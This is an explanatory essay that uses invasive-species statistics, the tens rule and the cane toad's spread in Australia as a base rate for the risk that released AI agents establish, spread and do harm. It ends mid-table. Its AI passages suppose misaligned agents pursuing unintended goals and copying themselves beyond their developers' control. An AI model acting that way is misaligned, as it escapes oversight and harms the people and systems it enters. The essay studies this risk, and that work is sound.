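# Invasive species as a guide to the risk from misaligned AI: rates of establishment, spread and harm

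## The steps from arrival to harm, and why they are compared with AI

An alien species is one that people have moved outside its native range, either on purpose, as with crops, livestock, garden plants and pets, or by accident, as with stowaways in cargo or ships' ballast water. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2024) summarise a global assessment by the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES in *Curbing the major and growing threats from invasive alien species is urgent and achievable*. They count at least 37,000 alien species with self-sustaining populations, and about 200 more reach new regions every year. Nobody has documented any harm from most of the 37,000, but a minority have done a great deal. The brown tree snake, for example, wiped out almost all of Guam's forest birds, including a flycatcher that lived nowhere else.

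Biologists have long tried to measure how often each of these outcomes occurs, and some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence are now interested in their counts. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools over many steps towards a goal. Like an introduced species, it is new to the surroundings people put it into. There is no long record of released agents from which to work out how often one does serious damage, so the question is whether the long record of released species can be used instead.

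### A chain in which each step can fail

Biologists describe an invasion as a chain of steps. People first carry living individuals to a new region. The species is introduced when it arrives in the wild there. Some sources also count plants living only in gardens and animals living only in cages as introduced, which can increase the number of cases considerably. From here on, "introduction" means arrival in the wild unless otherwise stated. The species is established, or naturalised in botanists' terms, when it forms a population that sustains itself without further arrivals or human care. It spreads when that population expands well beyond the place of introduction. The last step is harm, which means damage to native species and ecosystems, or to people's health and livelihoods.

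A species can stop at any step on the way to causing harm. A stowaway may die at sea, or a pair of escaped birds may leave no surviving young. A plant may persist for a century without spreading beyond one valley, and an insect may cross a continent without doing detectable damage.

Because each step depends on the one before, the chance of harm for an imported species is a product of conditional chances:

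P(harm) = P(introduction) × P(establishment | introduction) × P(spread | establishment) × P(harm | spread)

The upright bar reads "given", so the second term is the chance that a species establishes given that it has reached the wild. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a country imports 1,000 garden plants with these results:

| Stage | Species left | Share of the previous stage | Share of all imports |
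|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | 1,000 | | 100% |
| Introduced (growing wild) | 200 | 20% | 20% |
| Established | 50 | 25% | 5% |
| Spreading | 20 | 40% | 2% |
| Harmful | 5 | 25% | 0.5% |

The product is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.005, or five plants in a thousand. The same five plants are 2.5% of the species that reached the wild and 10% of those that established. All three figures are correct answers to "how often do alien plants do harm?", but they differ by up to a factor of twenty, so a rate is of little use without its denominator.

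Any attempt to borrow this calculation has to allow for compounding errors and for dependence between the steps. If the true chance at each of the four steps were double the figure in the table, the overall chance would be sixteen times as high, 8% instead of 0.5%. The steps are dependent because a plant that seeds heavily, for example, is more likely both to establish and to spread. Established plants are therefore an already filtered group, and applying their 40% rate of spread to all imports would overstate the danger.

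### The cane toad in Australia

The cane toad, *Rhinella marina*, is a large poisonous toad native to South America. Its history in Australia is unusually well documented at every step.

Sugar growers had taken the cane toad to Puerto Rico to eat the insects in their plantations, and in 1932 people moved 150 toads from there to Hawaii, according to *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations*. In Queensland, the grubs of native beetles ate the roots of the sugar cane, and government entomologists had searched for about 25 years without finding a remedy that was both effective and affordable. PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia* describes how they brought in the toad. In June 1935 one of the entomologists, Reginald Mungomery, caught 102 toads in Hawaii, and on 22 June he reached an experimental farm near Gordonvale, in the far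 north of Queensland, with 101 of them alive. The toads bred in a purpose-built enclosure. On 19 August, 58 days after Mungomery reached the farm, the entomologists released 2,400 toads at sites around the town.

Under the definition above, that release was the introduction, and the 101 toads in the enclosure were only an import. Historians have found no evidence that anyone first checked whether the toads would eat the Australian beetles, which were different species from those in Hawaii. The National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads* notes that nobody studied the likely effect on the environment. Another entomologist, Walter Froggatt, objected that the toad, an omnivore with no enemies that could breed all year, might become as great a pest as the rabbit. In December 1935 he persuaded the federal government to ban further releases. The sugar industry lobbied against the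 ban, the prime minister lifted it in September 1936, and growers then released toads across the cane districts. Particle's *Can drying them out stop the cane toads invasion of WA* dates their distribution along the eastern seaboard to 1937.

The year the toads became established is hard to determine. While growers kept adding toads, nobody could tell a self-sustaining population from one that depended on new arrivals. The toads' continued spread over more than eighty years shows that they did establish.

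The expansion also sped up. Shine, Alford and colleagues (2021), in *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads*, report that the north-western front advanced by less than 15 km a year at first and later by more than 50. They pooled 44 radio-tracking studies covering 650 animals and found that toads in the native range, Hawaii and eastern Australia move little, while the daily distance rose from about 20 metres to about 200 among toads crossing the tropical north. They explain this partly by evolution. The toads at the front are those that travelled furthest, and they breed with one another, so each generation there tends to travel further than the last. Offspring raised in captivity inherit the tendency. A forecast based on the front's early speed would have underestimated its later speed by a factor of more than three.

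Local conditions also mattered. The southern front, moving into cooler country, has advanced by less than 10 km a year. In Hawaii, where the Australian toads came from, porous volcanic soil makes long journeys risky and there was little empty habitat to move into, and the toads never developed the faster movement. The same stock spread at very different rates in different places, which suggests that a rate of spread depends on both the species and the place, and can mislead if treated as a property of the species alone.

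Toads entered Western Australia in 2009 and have since colonised its Kimberley region. They now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres, according to *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist with a toxic invader*.

The harm falls mainly on animals that eat frogs. Most Australian predators have no evolutionary history with toads of this family and die within minutes of trying to eat one, as Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) explain in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*. Some populations of freshwater crocodile fell by more than 70% after toads arrived, while others, especially those that seldom hunt on land, showed no effect, at least in the short term. The effect also varies among large monitor lizards. *Choose your meals carefully* records declines of over 90% in the yellow-spotted monitor, which remains rare where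 there are toads, while the lace monitor suffers where toads have just arrived but is common at many sites they colonised long ago. No single figure can therefore describe the harm done by even one invasive species in one country.

The first survey of the cane toad's damage to Australian wildlife appeared only in 1975, forty years after the toad's release, although Western Australia had listed it as vermin in 1950, some 59 years before any toad crossed the state's border (The Conversation, *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia*). The growers did not get what they wanted either. Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown found in *A famous failure* that sugar production did not rise significantly after the releases, possibly because the toads ate native predators that had been controlling the beetles.

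The toad is a good illustration because it completed every step, but for the same reason its case alone cannot be used to estimate how often introduced species do so. Estimating that rate requires counting failed introductions too, and those are seldom documented as thoroughly.

### Two meanings of "invasive"

Musseau, Bernard-Verdier and colleagues (2024), in *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science*, describe a continuing dispute over the meaning of "invasive", the most common word in this literature. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty on the subject, an invasive species is one that spreads beyond its natural range and also threatens biological diversity. Other definitions require only that it spreads. Roy and colleagues side with the treaty, defining an invasive alien species as an established one that spreads and has a negative impact.

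The choice of definition can change a published rate severalfold. In the invented example, 20 of the 50 established plants spread and 5 do harm. A biologist who uses "invasive" to mean "spreading" would report that 40% of established plants become invasive, while one who uses it to mean "harmful" would report 10%. A reader who sees only the word "invasive" could mistake the 40% for a rate of harm and overestimate the rate of harm fourfold.

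Musseau and colleagues avoid the term "invasive" in their own scheme and refer separately to establishment, spread and impact. The sections below do the same. Where they give a rate from a source that uses "invasive", they also explain what the word means in that source.

### From species to AI agents

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Roy and colleagues find evidence of negative impacts for about 3,500 of the 37,000 established alien species, a base rate of a little over 9%. The reference class here is alien species established anywhere in the world, so the rate excludes species that failed to establish. Species whose impacts nobody has studied are also counted as harmless.

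Any single case belongs to many reference classes. The cane toad released in Australia in August 1935 was an amphibian, a deliberate introduction and an agent of biological control (the use of one organism to suppress another), and each of these classes has its own record. Some of the records fit less well than they appear to. Roy and colleagues report success in more than 60% of 347 documented programmes of biological control against alien plants and invertebrates, but the toad falls outside this class because the cane beetles it was meant to control were native to Australia. AI differs from past cases far more than the toad did.

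An AI agent is released when its developer lets it act on systems outside the developer's own tests. The developer may sell access to the agent or publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy and run. An agent that gets out of a test by accident is more like the stowaway than the toad. A misaligned agent pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. An agent can also do harm without being misaligned, for example by obeying a criminal.

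Invasive species invite comparison with AI agents because the two kinds of entry have much in common. An established species multiplies without further help, and an agent is software, which can in principle be copied by anyone, or anything, with access to its files and a computer to run them. Both enter systems that are not adapted to them. *A conceptual map of invasion biology* (Enders, Havemann and colleagues, 2020) lists this idea for species as the hypothesis of ecological naivety, which holds that newcomers have the largest impacts in places that hold nothing similar. Agents enter offices, markets and computer networks that grew up around human users. Some entries are also permanent. Charles Darwin University's *Eradication would cost billions* (2026) reports that researchers led from Curtin University predict toads will invade the Pilbara, a region of Western Australia, by 2041 if nobody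 stops them, and judge that eradication there would then be virtually impossible and would cost billions of dollars. Many entries can be undone, however, before the newcomer is widespread. Roy and colleagues class 88% of 1,550 documented eradications as successful, notably those of vertebrates on islands, but success is extremely rare against species that have spread widely across a continent.

Set out in steps, the argument from species to AI runs as follows:

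1. Releasing an AI agent resembles introducing a species to a new region.
2. The rates at which introduced species establish, spread and do harm are known.
3. Nothing about AI makes those rates inapplicable to it.
4. So the rates for species give a starting probability that a released AI agent will establish, spread and do harm.

Data on invasive species provide only a starting probability for the risk from AI, which is an estimate made before examining AI itself. Evidence about AI should then change that estimate, and some published estimates of AI risk already use species data in this way. Every base rate comes from cases that differ from the new one in some respect, so it is not enough to object that animals are not computer programs. An objector has to name a difference that would change the rate, and preferably say whether it would raise or lower it.

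Defenders of the argument also have to justify their probabilities, because premise 1 claims only a similarity in structure, which doesn't determine how likely each step is. If each of four steps has a 90% chance of success, the overall chance is about 66%. If each has a 10% chance, which is roughly what the tens rule claims for species, the overall chance is 0.01%. Any numerical estimate therefore depends entirely on premises 2 and 3.

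Premise 3 is easier to challenge than the other premise. In the chain for species, harm follows spread, but an agent with access to a bank's systems might do great damage in an afternoon without copying itself. The species record also covers all introduced species, most of which have no documented harm, so the comparable rate for AI is the share of all released agents, including well-behaved ones, that do harm. Someone who already knows that a given agent is misaligned has information that this base rate doesn't include, and should start from a higher figure. Froggatt had this kind of information about the toad in 1935. He knew what it ate, how often it bred and how few enemies it had, so he could conclude that it was a bad risk without consulting the average record of imported animals.

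## The tens rule: what it claimed and on what evidence

Since the 1990s, a popular estimate has been that about one in a hundred introduced species becomes a pest. The figure follows from the tens rule, the claim that about one species in ten gets through each step from import to pest. In their chapter on the rule in Jeschke and Heger's *Invasion Biology* (2018), Jonathan Jeschke and Petr Pyšek trace it to a 1986 paper by the ecologist Mark Williamson and Brown. Williamson returned to the rule in 1993 and in 1996, when he and Fitter published a paper on why invaders vary in their success.

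### Three steps at one in ten each

The rule sorts species into four categories: imported, introduced, established and pest. The first three are the same as in the chain of steps from arrival to harm. Some authors call a pest an invasive species.

Under the tens rule, about 100 of every 1,000 imported species reach the wild, 10 establish and 1 becomes a pest. The chance of becoming a pest is 1 in 1,000 for an imported species, 1 in 100 for one that reaches the wild and 1 in 10 for one that establishes. The rule has no separate step for spread. Adding one at 10% would lower the chance for an imported species from 0.1% to 0.01%.

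Williamson did not mean exactly 10%. In 1996 he suggested a range of 5 to 20% for each step, which makes a large difference once the steps are multiplied:

| Rate at each step | Introduced species that become pests (two steps) | Imported species that become pests (three steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25%, or 1 in 400 | 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000 |
| 10% | 1%, or 1 in 100 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 20% | 4%, or 1 in 25 | 0.8%, or 1 in 125 |

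The highest and lowest rates that fit the rule differ by a factor of 4 at one step, 16 over two steps and 64 over three. These are extreme cases, in which every step is off in the same direction. Over two steps, a country could find that 1 in 400 of its introduced species became pests, or 1 in 25, and either result would agree with the rule.

That range is wide enough to reverse a policy decision. Economists who model whether border controls are worth their cost need the probability that an introduced species will become a pest, and Jeschke and Pyšek point out that the models are sensitive to how precisely it is known. Suppose a country expects 1,000 introductions, each pest costs it $10 million, and it could prevent all the introductions for $60 million. If 1 introduction in 100 produces a pest, the expected damage is $100 million and the controls are worth buying. At 1 in 25 the damage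 rises to $400 million, but at 1 in 400 it is only $25 million, which is less than the controls cost.

Later authors have also changed the steps. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* states the rule as a claim about Britain, where a tenth of imported organisms established and a tenth of those became pests. This version goes from import to establishment in one step, so 1 import in 100 becomes a pest, ten times as many as in the three-step version. The tens rule is therefore ambiguous for imported species unless the writer says which version they mean.

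### Where the ten per cent came from

According to Jeschke and Pyšek, the rule's proponents picked 10% to express the idea that most alien species fail to get through the invasion process and have no significant impact. They did not derive the number from a theory, and Jeschke and Pyšek say nobody developed the idea formally.

The idea behind the tens rule is sensible. The publisher's description of Williamson's *Biological Invasions* (1997, first published in 1996) states that most invasions fail and that most of those that succeed have minimal effects. There are good reasons to expect this, at least for establishment. *Predicting Invasions of Nonindigenous Plants and Plant Pests* (2002), by the US National Research Council, lists some of the things that kill off new arrivals: a hostile climate, competitors, predators, a shortage of food, hosts or mates, and bad luck, which is especially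 dangerous to a small population. Thousands of alien plant-eating insects reach the United States every year, and very few establish. These reasons explain why the rate should be low, but they would fit a rate of 3% or 30% about as well as 10%.

The case for 10% in particular therefore depends on the data, which were limited. *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) describes the original analysis as focused on small groups of plant species in Great Britain and Australia. *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary by NE CASC, the research centre behind the study, adds that the species came from only a handful of locations.

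Small samples give only rough estimates of a rate like this. If a botanist finds 3 pests among 30 established plants, the observed rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. With 30 pests among 300 plants, it narrows to about 7% to 14%. Rates near 10% in a few small groups are therefore weak evidence that the true rate is near 10%, even for plants in the places where botanists counted them.

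The rule is also usually stated for any species anywhere, including insects, fish, birds and mammals. A count of British plants is poor evidence about stowaway insects in Florida, which arrive by a different route and face a different climate and different enemies. The broader rule might still have been correct, but it needed separate evidence for each group.

### What the rule left undefined

"Pest" is the least clear of the rule's categories. In the mid-2000s, Falk-Petersen, Bøhn and Sandlund assessed the most common terms in invasion biology and found that biologists often used them inconsistently and inaccurately. The dispute over the word "invasive" affects the last step of the tens rule. In *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula*, the final 10% are established species that have spread widely, whether or not they do harm, while NE CASC defines them as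 species with negative impacts.

A parasite or pathogen can do damage as soon as it arrives, before it has established or spread. For this reason, Jeschke and Pyšek split the rule in two. Their "invasion tens rule" covers the steps from transport to introduction, establishment and spread, with 10% of species passing each step. Under their "impact tens rule", about 10% of established species and 1% of introduced species cause significant harm. They note that nobody had previously stated the 1% as part of the tens rule, although it follows from multiplying the rates for the last two steps.

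The rule also doesn't specify a time period or an area, and the rate of establishment depends on both. Most species arrive in a country more than once. Suppose each arrival of a certain kind of insect has an independent 2% chance of founding a lasting population. After five arrivals of each species, about 10% of the species will have established, as the rule predicts. After twenty arrivals, about 33% will have, even though the insects and the country haven't changed. Area matters because, as Jeschke and Pyšek point out, a species that people have brought several times to both Liechtenstein and the United States is more likely to find somewhere suitable in the United States, which has a much wider range of environments.

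### The exception for biological control

The rule's authors recorded exceptions, the most striking being biological control. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* reports that they found 61% of insects and other organisms released against weeds established and 32% controlled the weed. They explained this partly by the large numbers that people deliberately release. The National Research Council cites Williamson and Fitter for a lower figure, about 33%, for insects carefully chosen as biological control agents, compared with an estimated 10% for introduced insects in general.

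Both figures for establishment are above the rule's upper limit of 20%, and the gap widens when establishment is combined with the next step, becoming a pest. An agent that controls a weed has a large effect on what was there before, as a pest does, although the farmer welcomes it. Even if the 32% refers only to agents that had established, about 20% of all the agents released had such an effect, which is twenty times the rule's 1 in 100.

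The establishment rate was more than three times as high when people were trying to make the species succeed. For a forecaster, that matters more than the point the National Research Council makes with its 33% rate, which is that establishment is difficult even with expert help, though that is also true.

The paper on weed control also suggests a way to make its subject fit the rule, by counting damage to plants other than the target weed. It found that 8.4% of the introduced agents did some damage to such plants and 0.8% did moderate to massive damage, which is close to 10% and 1%. But in the original rule, 10% is the share of introduced species that establish, not the share that do any damage to the wrong plants. The match is weak confirmation, because researchers who can choose after the fact which outcomes to count as the steps will often find a pair that fits.

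### Why it spread, and what people did with it

Despite these problems, the rule became one of the best-known ideas in the field. In a survey of more than 350 experts, it came seventh out of 33 hypotheses about invasions. It has appeared in popular books and in an exhibition at the botanic garden in Potsdam, and Musseau and colleagues found that researchers often compare their lists of introduced and established species with its percentages. Jeschke and Pyšek describe it as a sort of "zombie idea", the ecologist Jeremy Fox's term for ideas that persist after being refuted because they are intuitively appealing and nothing equally intuitive has replaced them. The tens rule is easy to remember, and it provides a number where there is often no other available.

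Regal and Williamson both made early use of the rule in 1993, when they applied it to genetically modified organisms. There was little experience of releasing modified organisms but a great deal of releasing alien species, so the record for alien species could be used instead. The argument from species to AI agents relies on the same substitution and raises the same question about which reference class to use. A modified maize plant is new to the field in one sense, but it is still maize, and the record of ordinary maize might be a better guide to its behaviour than the record of all alien plants.

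Others used the rule in disputes over how seriously to take alien species in general. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some researchers have used it to play down aliens' potential impact, while others have called this dangerous and argued for precaution. *Biological invasions winning the science battles but losing the conservation war* suggests that research stressing how tiny a proportion of aliens become invasive may have been counter-productive for conservation.

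Even if the rule is correct, the risk also depends on the number of introductions, so the reassuring conclusion does not follow. If each introduced species independently has a 1% chance of becoming a pest, the chance of at least one pest is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, among 100 introductions and over 99% among 500. One pest may be enough to cause serious harm. Jeschke and Pyšek give the example of a single invasive lineage of chytrid fungus that threatens many amphibian species worldwide.

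### A law, an average or a default

People who cite the tens rule can mean at least three different things by it, and the evidence bears differently on each.

If the rule is a law, between 5 and 20% of the species in any reasonably large group should pass each step. One well-documented group outside that range would refute it, and biological control agents are such a group.

If the tens rule describes an average, groups can differ widely as long as the mean is about 10%, and a few exceptions do not refute it. But it is not safe to multiply the averages for separate steps, because a group that does well at one step may also do well at the next. Suppose that half of all introduced species belong to a group in which 1% pass each step, and the other half to a group in which 19% do. The average of the two groups is 10% at each step, so multiplying the averages gives 1%. The share that gets through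 both steps, however, is the average of 0.01% and 3.61%, which is 1.81%.

The rule can also serve as a default when nothing else is known about a newcomer. A default can be useful even if it is wrong for most groups, provided that people give it up once they know more. For example, someone who plans to release an insect against a weed should start from the 61% instead. But the cases behind a default must at least roughly resemble the new one, and this is hard to show when nothing is known about the newcomer.

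Williamson's tens rule is much better read as a rough average than as a law, since he allowed a fourfold range at each step and recorded exceptions outside it. Later counts have undermined even that reading, because most are well above 10%. He used the rule more like a default when he applied it to genetically modified organisms, which were not among the groups he had counted. AI agents were not among those groups either, so anyone who applies the rule to AI is also using it as a default and has to defend it as one.

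## What later counts found for plants and animals

The most serious challenge to the tens rule came from counts of vertebrates. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, covered all the mammals, birds and freshwater fish native to either continent. People had introduced only about 5% of these species from one continent to the other. About half of the introduced species established, and about half of those spread, which is how Jeschke and Strayer define "invasive".

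Of every 1,000 native species, people took about 50 across the Atlantic, 25 established and 12 or 13 spread. So 25% of the introduced species became invasive, compared with 1% under the rule. Just over 1% of the native species became invasive, but this doesn't confirm the rule, because the rule's 1% is a share of introduced species.

European species were more likely to enter North America than North American species were to enter Europe, but Jeschke and Strayer found no clear difference in how well the two groups did once they arrived. This counts against an old belief that Eurasian species are exceptionally good invaders. It also suggests that the 50% figure is not peculiar to one of the two continents.

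The figure does not show differences among vertebrates. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, analysed introductions of mammals and birds worldwide. On average, 79% of introduced mammals established, and 63% of those became invasive. For birds the rates were 50% and 34%. His definition of "invasive" does not seem to require harm, since he writes only that many invasive species cause damage. Multiplied together, the rates imply that about 50% of introduced mammals and 17% of introduced birds became invasive, roughly a threefold difference.

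Species that are more likely to pass one step can also be less likely to pass later ones. In *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America*, Jeschke and Strayer (2006) found that people were much more likely to introduce game species than species nobody hunts, but that the game species, once introduced, tended to be less likely to establish and spread. People may have introduced a deer or a pheasant because they wanted to hunt it, which does not help it survive afterwards.

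### Records, species and populations

Rates for different animals are hard to compare because biologists do not all count the same thing. *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders* (Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues, 2012) counted records of introductions, so a species that people took to ten places can appear ten times. The amphibian records included 206 successes and 165 failures, from 161 species and 55 locations. The reptile records included 560 successes and 641 failures, from 469 species and 116 locations.

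Pooling the records gives a success rate of 56% for amphibians and 47% for reptiles. Ferreira and colleagues report means of 67% and 62%. A mean can exceed the pooled rate if it averages separate rates for smaller units, such as locations. Suppose an island has 2 records, both successes, and a continent has 98 records, of which 40 are successes. The pooled rate is 42%, but the average of the island's 100% and the continent's 41% is about 70%. Both calculations put amphibians and reptiles far above 10%. The rates were lower in Europe and North America, where Ferreira and colleagues presumed the data to be good, which may mean that unrecorded failures inflate the figures elsewhere.

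Another way is to count each species once, as a success if it has established anywhere. By this measure, over 55% of introduced frog and lizard species have succeeded, but only 14% of introduced crocodile species, according to *A taxonomically and geographically constrained information base limits non-native reptile and amphibian risk assessment*. Species that people have introduced many times are more likely to count as successes, because one success is enough however many other introductions failed.

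At the other extreme, some biologists count each introduced population. *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations* states that most introduced populations die out within a few generations, and gives establishment rates from 10% for invasive weeds to 30% for conservation programmes and biological control. A rate of 30% per population is compatible with a much higher rate per species, because a species may be introduced more than once. If two independent introductions each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%.

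A species' chances of establishing in different places are probably not independent, because some species do well almost wherever they go. *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds*, a study of 95 species in Taiwan, found that the best predictor of establishment there was the number of countries a species had invaded. Of the 39 species with a record of invading at least two countries, 59% established in Taiwan, compared with 23% of the other 56. The overall rate works out at about 38%, but it is a poor guide for a bird whose invasion history is known.

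*The invasion ecology of mammals* (Clout and Russell, 2008) classes 124 land mammals as successful invaders, which is 2.6% of all living species, including those nobody has ever moved. This is consistent with the 79% of introduced mammals that established, since people have never introduced most mammals anywhere. The proportion of invaders is relatively high among hoofed mammals, carnivores, and rabbits and hares, groups that include much of the world's livestock, pets and game.

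For the same reason, the high rates may not apply to species that have stayed in their native range. *A taxonomically and geographically constrained information base* points out that about 6,200 lizard species and 6,600 frog species have never had the opportunity to establish elsewhere, so their potential to do so is unknown. People chose many of the introduced species for being hardy, useful or easy to keep, and a random sample of the world's frogs might establish less often.

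### Two reviews across groups

*Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) found 74 tests of the tens rule in scientific journals. Of these, 50 concerned the step from introduction to establishment, 17 the step after it, and only 7 the step from transport to release. The paper counted a test as support if the rate was between 5 and 20%, the range Williamson had suggested. It treated rates below 5% or between 20 and 25% as undecided, and rates above 25% as evidence against the rule.

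Only 28% of the tests supported the tens rule. Support was stronger for plants and invertebrates than for vertebrates, but did not exceed 50% in any group or habitat. The rule is only meant to describe a pattern, which should be easier than explaining one, yet it did no better than several explanatory hypotheses in the same review. For example, 77% of tests supported the hypothesis that established invaders make it easier for others to follow.

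A tally like this shows how often the rule fails but not by how much, since a rate of 26% and a rate of 79% both count as one test against it. Jeschke and Pyšek therefore enlarged the set to 102 tests from 65 publications and estimated average rates. Across all groups, more than 40% of introduced species established and more than 30% of established species spread. They had too few tests of the step from transport to introduction to reach a clear result. Combining the steps, they found these averages for each group:

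- 24% of plants passed each step, from 21 tests. The plants include algae.
- 23% of invertebrates did, from 8 tests.
- 51% of vertebrates did, from 34 tests.

They therefore proposed replacing the tens rule, at least for the steps up to spread, with a 50% rule for vertebrates and a 25% rule for other organisms. The averages for all groups together are a poor guide to alien species in general, because more than half of the single-group tests are about vertebrates. Biologists have tested the rule most often on mammals and birds because they know most about failed introductions of those animals.

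How Jeschke and Pyšek calculated the averages affects what they mean. They used a random-effects meta-analysis, a method that assumes the true rate differs from one study to the next and estimates the mean of those true rates. In outline, each test receives the weight

w = 1 / (v + τ²)

where v is the sampling variance of that test's rate, which shrinks as the number of species grows, and τ² is the variance of the true rates between tests. Take two tests that both find a rate of 25%, one with 20 species and the other with 500. Their sampling variances are about 0.0094 and 0.0004. If true rates typically differ by 20 percentage points, τ² is 0.04, and the larger test has only about 1.2 times the weight of the smaller one despite having 25 times as many species.

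The result is therefore closer to an average over studies than over species. It also estimates the middle of a wide range, so even a very precise average of 51% for vertebrates would not mean the next group of vertebrates will be near 51%, as the figures for crocodiles and mammals show.

The two reviews and the two earlier counts of vertebrates are not fully independent, because Jeschke is an author of all four and the 2018 review builds on the data collected for the 2012 one. That makes Ferreira and colleagues' work on amphibians and reptiles a more valuable check, and its results support the finding that about half or more of introduced vertebrates establish. The case against 10% is weaker for plants. The average of 24% is only slightly above Williamson's upper limit of 20%, and Jeschke and colleagues would have classed a single test with that result as undecided.

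### Why the plant rate rises with the area considered

Pfadenhauer and Bradley ran the largest of these tests for plants, using a database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive species. They looked only at the last step of the rule and defined a plant as invasive if it had negative impacts, so their rates are not comparable with rates of spread. NE CASC puts the total at more than 12,000 species, which suggests that the two counts do not overlap, so dividing 2,924 by 9,501 would not give a worldwide rate.

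On average, 17% of established non-native plants were invasive at the scale of a country and 25% at the scale of a continent. Among places with at least 2,000 recorded non-native species, the rate ranged from 7.2% to 33.8%, and it was higher on islands and in the tropics. Pfadenhauer and Bradley conclude that the tens rule is a poor general estimate for plants, and NE CASC suggests a "twenties rule". However, NE CASC puts the average in the northeastern United States and neighbouring Canadian provinces at 11.1%, and it advises land managers in places with low rates to keep assuming about 10%.

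The average for countries is less damaging to the rule than that conclusion implies, because it lies within Williamson's range of 5 to 20% and the rule's original evidence also came from individual countries. The average for continents is outside the range, but the rule was based on British and Australian plants and was not obviously meant to cover whole continents.

The difference between 17% and 25% may seem odd, since a continent is made up of countries. It can arise from the way lists combine. Suppose two countries each have 100 established alien plants, of which 17 are invasive, and that 60 of the established plants are the same in both. Together the countries have 140 established species. The number that are invasive in at least one country depends on how far the two lists of invasive plants overlap:

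| Invasive plants common to both countries | Invasive in at least one country | Rate for the two countries together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 24% |
| 5 | 29 | 21% |
| 10 | 24 | 17% |
| 17 | 17 | 12% |

The combined rate exceeds 17% only if the countries share a smaller proportion of their invasive plants than of their established ones. This would happen if many plants establish widely but do harm in only some places. A plant that is harmless in nine countries and harmful in a tenth counts as harmless in nine of the national figures, but as invasive in the figure for the continent.

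Differences in research could have the same effect. If botanists have studied a plant's impact in only one country, other countries' lists will not class it as invasive even if it does just as much harm there. The continental rate would then be nearer the truth. But if plants really do harm in some countries and not others, both rates are correct. A national agency deciding whether to admit a plant needs the rate for its own country, while the continental rate of 25% is more useful for judging whether the plant will do harm anywhere on the continent.

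Establishment can also rise with area, but not in every group. For mammals and birds, Jeschke found no significant relationship between success and the size of the island or continent that received them. The size of the area behind a borrowed rate still needs checking, because for plants the choice of area alone can raise the rate by nearly half.

### Insects, fish and microbes

Most animal species are invertebrates, but Jeschke and Pyšek's 23% average for them comes from just eight tests. The average covers worms, molluscs and crustaceans as well as insects, so it is weak evidence about insects in particular. In *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi*, a paper on insect pests and the wasps that attack them, Wright and Au (2026) still cite the 25% rule as the proposed replacement for the tens rule and offer no newer estimate.

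About 17 to 20 new species, insects and others, establish in Hawaii each year, and Wright and Au list the eight most significant insect pests of the past twenty years. At that pace, some 340 to 400 species would have established over the same period, so the eight are about 2% of them. That figure covers only the worst pests, and including minor ones would raise it. These data don't show what share of arriving insects establish, which would require a count of those that arrived and died out.

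The records for land flatworms, which travel with potted plants, have the same gap. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* reports that many introduced species live only in parks, gardens and plant nurseries, and that in most cases nothing is known about unsuccessful introductions.

Fish are better documented, but the records often cover only species that became established. *A Global Account of Established Non‐Native Fish Species* (2025) counts 841 established non-native species in North America, 722 in Asia and 363 in Europe, with 719 in the United States alone. These totals don't give a rate of establishment, because they don't include the number of species introduced. North America may have more than twice as many established species as Europe because fish do better there, because people have introduced more of them, or because biologists have searched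 more thoroughly. The best evidence for a rate is still the 50% that Jeschke and Strayer found for fish, mammals and birds together.

Habitat may matter as well as the kind of organism. Jeschke and Pyšek found that freshwater species passed each step significantly more often than land species, with marine species in between. But they had 52 tests for land species, 5 for freshwater species and 4 for marine species, so a few studies of unusually successful fish could account for much of the difference.

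The comparison of groups has no separate figure for bacteria, viruses or fungi. A useful rate would be very hard to obtain, because microbes constantly arrive unseen on people, animals and goods, and people usually notice them only when they cause disease. A list of introduced microbes drawn from disease reports would therefore contain almost only harmful ones.

### From introduction to spread

The table collects the main results. The steps run from introduction to establishment and from establishment to "invasive", unless the row describes something else.

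| Group | Region | Step | Rate | Meaning of "invasive" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freshwater fish, mammals and birds | Europe and North America | Native to introduced | about 5% | not applicable | Jeschke and Strayer |
| Freshwater fish, mammals and birds | Europe and North America | Introduced to established | about 50% | not applicable | Jeschke and Strayer |
| Freshwater fish, mammals and birds | Europe and North America | Established to invasive | about 50% | spread | Jeschke and Strayer |
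| Mammals | World | Introduced to established | 79% | not applicable | Jeschke |
| Mammals | World | Established to invasive | 63% | harm not required | Jeschke |
| Birds | World | Introduced to established | 50% | not applicable | Jeschke |
| Birds | World | Established to invasive | 34% | harm not required | Jeschke |
| Birds | Taiwan | Introduced to established | about 38% | not applicable | *Contrasting determinants* |
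| Amphibians | World | Introduced to established, by record | 67% (mean), 56% (pooled) | not applicable | Ferreira and colleagues |
| Reptiles | World | Introduced to established, by record | 62% (mean), 47% (pooled) | not applicable | Ferreira and colleagues |
| Vertebrates | Many regions | Average of steps up to spread | 51% | spread | Jeschke and Pyšek |
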